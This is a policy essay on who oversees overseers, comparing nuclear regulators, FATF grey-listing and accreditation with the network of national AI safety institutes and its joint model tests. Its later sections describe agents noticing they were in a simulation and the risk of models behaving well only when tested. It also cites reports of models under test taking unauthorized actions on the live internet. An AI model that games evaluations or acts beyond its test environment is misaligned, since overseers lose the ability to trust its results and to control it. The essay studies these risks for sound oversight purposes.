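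According to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, Japan's plant operators assumed that a major nuclear accident could not happen, and neither regulators nor the government challenged them. The 2007 team's priorities suggest that inviting foreign reviewers did not remove this shared complacency.

Japan replaced NISA after the accident. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports that another IAEA mission, in 2016, praised how quickly Japan had set up a new, independent regulator with greater powers. The team still found inspections wanting and suggested changing the law to make them more effective. This time a follow-up team did come, in January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020). The reviewers had no more legal power than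 in 2007, but they were now advising a country that had suffered the accident.

### When banks act on the peers' verdict

Governments also evaluate one another's defences against money laundering and terrorist financing, and a bad result can be expensive. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the standards. Officials from other countries examine a government's laws, visit the country and judge whether the laws work in practice. The members then discuss the report and adopt it by consensus.

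A country with very poor results normally has a year to fix its main weaknesses. If it makes too little progress, FATF can put it on the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring. For the most serious cases, which in 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, FATF calls on all countries to take extra precautions or countermeasures.

FATF has no authority over banks, but bank supervisors expect banks to look harder at business from risky countries. The EU has its own legal list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's. The extra checks cost money, and a bank may find it cheaper to drop the customer. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The figure is uncertain because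 countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors.

By contrast, no bank or foreign government had to treat Japan differently if it ignored the nuclear reviewers' advice. FATF also shows that peers can be willing to impose a costly penalty on their own members. It put two members on its grey list, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and later removed both.

Stronger consequences can lead to compliance only on paper. A government that fears the list may pass the laws assessors look for and then prosecute hardly anyone. FATF tried to prevent this by grading both whether the laws exist and how well they work.

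The threat is also weaker against a country that banks can't avoid. Few could afford to drop their American customers, for example. In 2016 the United States received the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but it has never been on the grey list. This does not prove favouritism, because a single bad grade is not enough for listing.

The banks' reaction also does not show that the peers were right. Banks act on the list without repeating the evaluation, so if FATF lists a country by mistake, their reaction makes the mistake more costly.

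### Does a circle end the regress or hide it?

According to one view, a circle of peers can end the oversight regress because oversight need only be good enough for outsiders to act on. A toy importer, for example, needs unsafe toys to be rare enough, but she does not need proof that everyone in the chain is trustworthy. Another overseer is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden it adds.

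Suppose that, of every 100,000 toys, 200 would contain too much lead without accreditation and 80 would with it. Peer evaluation of the accreditation bodies would lower the number to 60, and another body that checked the peer evaluators would lower it to 57. If each unsafe toy does 5,000 euros of harm, peer evaluation would prevent 100,000 euros of harm and the additional body would prevent another 15,000. If that body would cost 40,000 euros, it makes sense not to add it, even though 60 toys would still be unsafe.

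These numbers are invented, and the weak point is where real ones would come from. If the accreditation bodies told the importer that only 60 toys were unsafe, she would be trusting the circle's estimate of its own performance, and the true number might be 150. But if inspectors bought toys at random from shops and tested them, she could decide whether the system was good enough without trusting the peers.

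Those who think the circle hides the regress cite what happens as overseers multiply. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Who is Watching the Watchdog?* summarises research on certifiers, accreditation bodies and their associations, based on interviews, documents and observed meetings. It starts from the paradox that an auditor, to be seen as independent, needs another organisation to vouch for it and so becomes dependent on that organisation. The research found that attempts to secure independence may lead to "escalating layers of control". These layers sometimes grow into a worldwide order that resembles a single organisation without being one, and that dilutes responsibility.

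EU accreditation bodies are a clear example of the paradox, because they must be independent, yet the law obliges them to join EA and follow its requirements. Fredriksson (2018), in *(In)Dependence in Meta-Organisations*, suggests treating this membership as a form of dependence and asks whether it also makes independent auditing more legitimate.

Responsibility could easily become diluted, because every overseer may have done what the rules required even when something goes wrong. If an accredited laboratory passes a toy that poisons a child, its accreditation body can reply that it followed the standard, the peer evaluators that they only sampled the files, and the member state that it took the utmost account of their report. The Commission oversees the system as a whole, not the laboratory.

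But the Regulation does require one of them, the member state, to act when an accreditation body fails to meet its requirements. A law can therefore reduce the risk of dilution by naming who must act. The Stockholm studies show how layers accumulate but do not measure whether each layer makes products safer. Several layers that each catch some faults may be worth having even if nobody feels fully responsible.

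The American sociologist Susan Shapiro made a more general argument in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People who can't watch their fund managers or doctors rely on guardians of trust, such as auditors, licensing boards and insurers. The public can't watch the guardians either, so each new protection creates another relationship that someone can abuse. Peer evaluation, for example, is meant to prevent leniency, but it also gives evaluators a new opportunity to trade leniency. The protection can still be useful, since the new opportunities for abuse may do less harm than the old ones.

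In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own controls instead of its work, that organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit, and that people respond to failed audits by demanding more auditing. Japan's growing collection of nuclear overseers fits his account, as does Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen, which judged the firm's system of quality control. Accreditation evaluators are less open to this criticism when they watch assessors at work, although those assessors are still checking somebody else's test.

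### Can an outside check stop the regress?

The regress argument assumes that an overseer deserves trust only if another trustworthy body oversees it. The kilogram comparisons are a counterexample, because agreement between two very different methods is itself a reason to trust the laboratories. Nuclear regulators have no such test, because severe accidents are so rare that a badly regulated plant can run for decades without one. Outsiders therefore have to rely on other experts, but oversight by experts doesn't guarantee good regulation. NISA was unprepared for a severe accident even though the Safety Commission rechecked its licensing work and foreign peers reviewed the agency.

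The argument also assumes that whoever oversees an overseer is an overseer too, and so needs the same supervision. This is true of the European Commission, which funds EA from the EU budget. The European Court of Auditors audits that budget, and national audit offices have reviewed the Court. The chain of oversight above EA therefore leads to another group of peers.

Some outside checks stop the regress because nobody has to accept the result on one overseer's word. A tsunami can expose a weak sea wall whether or not anyone trusts the people who approved it. A lead test on a toy from a shop needs a competent chemist, but the manufacturer or a consumer group can have another laboratory repeat it by a different method. These checks have practical limits. Random tests work for toys, which are cheap and numerous, but a nuclear accident provides its evidence too late.

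The third premise is that no body oversees itself, even through the bodies it oversees. Regulators that evaluate one another in a circle give up this premise, yet the EU obliges national authorities to act on the circle's verdicts. This is reasonable if outside evidence could still reveal that the members have become lenient. If the authorities learn about the members' work only from the members, the law merely obliges everyone else to rely on the members' trust in one another.

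Courts and parliaments are harder to classify. They can fail, and they often rely on experts from the profession under investigation. But their authority does not depend on knowing more about reactors than a regulator does. A parliament can abolish an agency because voters elected it to make such decisions. It can settle who decides, even though its vote can't determine whether a reactor is safe. Peers, by contrast, can recognise bad technical work but usually cannot force a government to act on it.

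A parliament also has to keep paying attention. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which re-examined the accident ten years later, valued the parliamentary inquiry as a new form of parliamentary oversight in Japan. But neither that inquiry nor the government's appeared to have planned a re-examination after ten years. If a date for one had been set when the parliamentary inquiry reported, parliament would have had to check what the government had done, even if nobody was still angry.

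## Networks of AI safety institutes as mutual evaluators

Nine countries and the European Union have linked their AI safety institutes in a network. Its members have tested models together three times, but no member appears to have had a peer evaluation.

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's mission statement (2024) describes plans to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It qualifies each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and none of the plans covers examining the institutes themselves.

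In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits a body that compares measurements, as metrology institutes do, but it gives members no clearer mandate to judge one another.

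### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot test, October–November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Language test, to February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
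| Agent test, published July 2025 | Two models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking puzzles | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia for hacking |

The pilot test came closest to a comparison between metrology institutes, because three institutes measured the same model separately. Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams then shared code and output logs and read transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and in the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's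 score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. If the published uncertainties are standard errors, the remaining gap between the British and American scores is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance or another small difference in method.

This is the closest members have come to examining one another's work, and it uncovered a real fault. But the teams looked for it because their results disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty software, they might have agreed on about 90 per cent, and nobody would have had reason to open the logs. They also knew whose score was out of line and in which direction, whereas a metrology institute rechecking an odd result is not told the direction. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between sealed results.

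The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text cannot answer, so a model that invents answers loses points. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The scores differed because the American team had spent more time on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, the same difference in effort would have made the model look safer to the institute that tried less hard.

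For the language test, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore collected the answers, and each institute judged those in the languages its staff knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time on average. A third model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, and the rate exceeded 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the model graded as acceptable.

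Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. For a request about disabling copyright protection, the models gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French reviewer thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their mind on a second reading. Such disagreements explain only a minority of the differences between languages, since more than 80 per cent came from real differences in the models' answers. The Japanese team noted that reviewers could see which model had answered and what the machine judge had decided. The true gap between human and machine judgments may therefore be larger than the measured one.

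The agent test examined two models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of the fraud and leak tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Two machine judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's human verdicts on the English answers, a small-scale form of peer review.

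The hacking puzzles exposed mistakes by the evaluators. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like these can make a model seem less capable than it is.

The published report contains some slips, although nine members contributed to it. The detailed analysis says that Model E did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. Canada's section gives Model A's rate of safe behaviour in English as 57.1 per cent and France's gives 60 per cent, perhaps because one of them left out tasks that reviewers could not judge. Neither slip is serious in an exercise about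 methods, but having many contributors does not replace having a reader whose job is to look for faults.

The United States did not take part in the language and agent tests, though the hacking puzzles ran partly on American code. It did attend the directors' meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025).

### Testing a model and examining an institute

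A joint test compares the results several institutes get on the same model, while a peer evaluation would assess whether outsiders can trust one institute's work on tests nobody else repeats.

Institutes test unreleased models under harder conditions than those of the pilot, which used a model that anyone could download, public questions and weekly meetings between technical staff. An institute that examines an unreleased model depends on the developer for access and information, and few outsiders can check its result. Its staff may accept the developer's account of how the model was set up, or a ministry may delay an unwelcome finding. Evaluators could not detect either problem from a good score in a joint test, but they might find evidence of it in the institute's drafts and letters.

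Joint tests can reveal faults that a review of procedures might miss. Evaluators might find an institute's procedures in perfect order and never notice that its grading software cuts off long answers, which is the kind of fault the pilot test revealed. A serious system of mutual evaluation would need both procedural reviews and joint tests.

The documents that members published in 2026 are also about tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members agree that evaluators should state their aims beforehand, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and report uncertainty. Members had not settled what information evaluators should share or how flexible a reporting template should be.

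In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It advises them to check a machine grader against human judgement on a representative sample, and to record each change they make while refining a test. It covers only automated tests that others have already designed. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results, although the members' latest joint test was about agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) states that later guidance will pay particular attention to them.

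An institute could follow all of this advice and still let a minister suppress its findings. The institutes have not published a standard that covers their own impartiality, whereas ISO/IEC 17011 covers the impartiality of accreditation bodies.

| Part of accreditation | Accreditation bodies | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | ISO/IEC 17011 | Guidance on running tests, but no standard for an institute |
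| Qualified evaluators | Trainees advance through supervised evaluations | Staff who can test models, but no known scheme for training them to examine institutes |
| Witnessed tests | Evaluators watch assessors at work | Joint work on shared tests; no known witnessing of an institute's ordinary tests |
| File access | Evaluators sample the body's files | Shared code and logs in the pilot test, but no general right to see files |
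| Decision group | Other members vote on the report | None |
| Sanction | Suspension or expulsion from the arrangement | None |

The members could agree to create most of the missing parts. They already have people who can read a test log, and they could base a standard on their consensus list, adding rules on independence, staffing and security.

A sanction is harder to create because members have little to lose. Nothing in the Network's documents obliges a government or developer to accept another institute's results. In this respect the institutes resemble national audit offices more than accreditation bodies. They could begin with invited reviews, as the audit offices did, but agree in advance to publish every report.

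Peer evaluation would matter more if regulators began to accept one another's tests. Developers would not have to take ten versions of the same test, and an institute that failed its peer evaluation would lose this acceptance, which both its government and developers value.

### An illustration: five evaluators visit an institute

The institute, its visitors and all the figures in this example are invented. The institute has carried out 20 evaluations of AI models in two years. A committee of the Network draws four evaluators by lot from qualified staff at other institutes, excluding any institute that this one has recently reviewed. It adds an inspector of biological laboratories, who knows little about AI but a great deal about containment. The evaluators have five questions:

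- Did each test measure what the institute claimed it measured?
- Did the model have the time, tools and working environment it needed to succeed?
- Did the human and machine graders judge its answers correctly?
- Did a developer or ministry change a conclusion without giving evidence?
- Could a model under test have reached anything outside the test environment?

The last question is a practical one, because Business Standard reported in August 2026 that models being tested at the UK institute had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet.

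Before the visit, the evaluators draw five of the 20 files at random. If four of the 20 contain a serious fault, the evaluators have a 72 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. Reading eight files would raise the chance to 90 per cent. They read the raw logs as well as the reports, because a report may record only that the model failed, whereas the log shows, for example, that the model was looking for a file that did not exist.

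On site, the evaluators watch the staff test a model that anyone can download, so no developer's permission is needed. Another institute has planted ten faults in the test, including a missing file, a limit that cuts off long answers, and a machine grader that accepts any answer beginning with a warning. The staff find seven. The three they miss all concern grading, so the evaluators return to the old files and look at the grading more closely.

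The visitors regrade 200 old answers without seeing the institute's verdicts, and disagree with it about 24 of them. The institute was more lenient in 21 of the 24. If disagreements were equally likely to go in either direction, the institute would be more lenient in at least 21 of 24 about once in 7,200 attempts. The institute may be too lenient, or the visitors may be unusually strict. To find out, the visitors send the 24 answers to university reviewers who do not know which verdict came from whom.

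The evaluators also compare drafts with final reports. In one case, the institute removed a warning about a model's hacking skill after the developer commented on the draft. The institute explains that the developer had found a mistake in the test, and it can produce the corrected results. The evaluators accept the change but ask the institute to keep such evidence on file from now on.

The institute then has three months to find out how far the lenient grading affected its earlier work. Members who took no part in the visit decide whether its correction is good enough. They publish the evaluators' names, the number of files read, the faults found and whether the institute has fixed them, but no details that would help someone misuse a model.

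If each of the five evaluators spends four weeks on a visit, the visit takes 20 weeks of work. Evaluating ten institutes every two years would then take about 100 weeks of work a year, or roughly two full-time jobs across the Network. Accreditation bodies wait four years between evaluations, but that would be too long here because the Network went from testing written answers to testing agents in about half a year.

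### Few members, and fewer able evaluators

Ten members are enough for mutual peer evaluation in principle, but their capacities differ. Singapore ran the language test in all ten languages. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for its share of the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A smaller institute can still notice things that a larger one would miss. Kenya, for example, judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test. But a team reviewing how an institute tests for hacking skills needs hacking specialists, and only a few members may be able to spare them.

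If only two institutes had such specialists, they would have to review each other. In the earlier retaliation model, with the same invented values, honest reviewing is in a member's interest in a circle of ten with random assignment if the risk of a scandal exceeds 9 per cent. If two members of that circle always review each other, the risk must exceed 81 per cent. Using specialists from universities or private testing firms could spare the two institutes from reviewing each other, provided those specialists do not work for the developers whose models the institute under review tests.

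### Access, secrecy and national interest

Britain's institute gets access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it could lose this access. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September 2026 the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

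Foreign evaluators would almost certainly need the developer's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to watch a test of such a model. The evaluators' own institutes also need the goodwill of the same developers. If an institute had softened a finding to keep its access, its peers might sympathise too much to object. In laboratory accreditation, by contrast, evaluators rarely depend on the laboratory whose file they are reading. A legal right to test models would reduce the pressure on both the institute and its reviewers, but no government can give its institute that right over a model the developer keeps out of the country.

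Secrecy also limits what peers can read. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian proposal still lets evaluators withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Mistakes in these tests could do the most harm, so these tests most need peer review.

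Britain and Canada plan to exchange sensitive information on AI partly through the Five Eyes, according to the text of their agreement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and includes four of the Network's members. Staff from those four could read one another's most sensitive files, while evaluators from other countries examined grading, staffing and independence. The drawback is that a small group of close allies within the Network would be responsible for the most dangerous subjects.

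Governments may also disagree about what an institute is for. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that at an international meeting in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Peers can respect these differences if they judge only whether an institute's evidence supports its conclusions. The decision to allow a model onto the market is political, and foreign evaluators have no standing to make it.

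### Shared tools and models that notice the test

Two software platforms support much of the joint testing. Singapore built Moonshot and Britain built Inspect, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute. Sharing software saves small institutes a lot of work and makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in the software can also cause the same error in several institutes' tests.

The Network's guidance increases this risk in one respect. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, since differences in scores might otherwise come from the grading. This is sound advice for ranking models, but machine judges were usually too lenient in the agent test, and institutes that all relied on the same judge would share its leniency. They could keep a common grader for comparisons and have each institute regrade a sample by its own method. The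 kilogram laboratories follow the same principle when they compare balances with silicon spheres.

Using a different method does not help if the model changes its behaviour during tests. Seah and colleagues report that agents sometimes seemed to realise they were in a simulation. In the English tasks, this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. One agent created a false identity as instructed and then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. If a more capable model recognised tests and behaved well only during them, every institute could get the same reassuring result, and a joint test would seem to confirm it.

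Models can also get good safety results simply because they are unable to complete a harmful task. In the Farsi tasks, the Canadian reviewers found that models sometimes left harmful work unfinished because they could not operate the translated tools. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate might think these models were being cautious. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

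Peer evaluation cannot supply a skill that all the institutes lack. Peers can still check whether an institute told its government what its tests would fail to detect, and whether it searched the logs for signs that the model had recognised the test. For what peers cannot check, the institutes need outside checks, such as reports of how models behave after release. A serious incident would come too late to serve as a check.

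### Proposals for overseeing AI evaluators

Britain and Canada have come closest to an official plan for contact between institutes. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, their two institutes will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The governments also want compatible standards that allow "recognition" of good security practices, which differs from recognising each other's test results. Visiting staff would learn a lot about how the other institute works, but they would have no duty to report faults and no right to see every file. Two institutes on their own are also a poor basis for mutual evaluation.

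Other governments have proposed a higher body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders called on 21 September for mandatory testing and independent evaluations. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and make verification possible. Such a body might evaluate the national institutes so that they don't have to evaluate one another. But the call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Without American support, a UN inspector would have even more trouble getting access to American models than the British institute has had.

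At a meeting convened by France on 9 November, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a more modest idea, a public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results, according to Libnanews. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. If the directory included the evaluator's name and the date, researchers could later compare each institute's verdicts with what the models did after release. This would provide an outside check on the institutes without relying on their opinions of one another.

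Developers would keep more of the choice for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work. It says the right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and how much expertise the developer already has, and it expects standards to take longer to develop. This flexibility is reasonable while testing methods are changing so quickly, but it lets developers choose their examiners, as American accounting firms once did.

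OpenAI has also promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies to discuss how to conduct high-risk tests safely, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*. Evaluators need to hear what a developer knows about its models, but the developer should not also decide which evaluators are competent, because it has a conflict of interest.

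State laws offer an alternative in which auditors answer to public authorities. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026, and Gizmodo described California's registry of AI auditors in September 2026. An auditor who can be removed from an official register has more to lose than any institute in the Network. But a register is of little use until somebody decides whether the auditors on it can test an agent properly.

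If the states do not want to make that judgement themselves, national institutes are obvious candidates, since they already write guidance for third-party evaluators. They would then act as accreditation bodies. An auditor would test the developer's model, an institute would vouch for the auditor, and other institutes would examine the institute. If an institute failed its peer evaluation, a state could stop accepting the auditors it had approved. The institutes would therefore have a new reason to keep their faults confidential, as accreditation bodies do. Legislators should decide what the institutes must publish about their evaluations before the law begins to rely on them.
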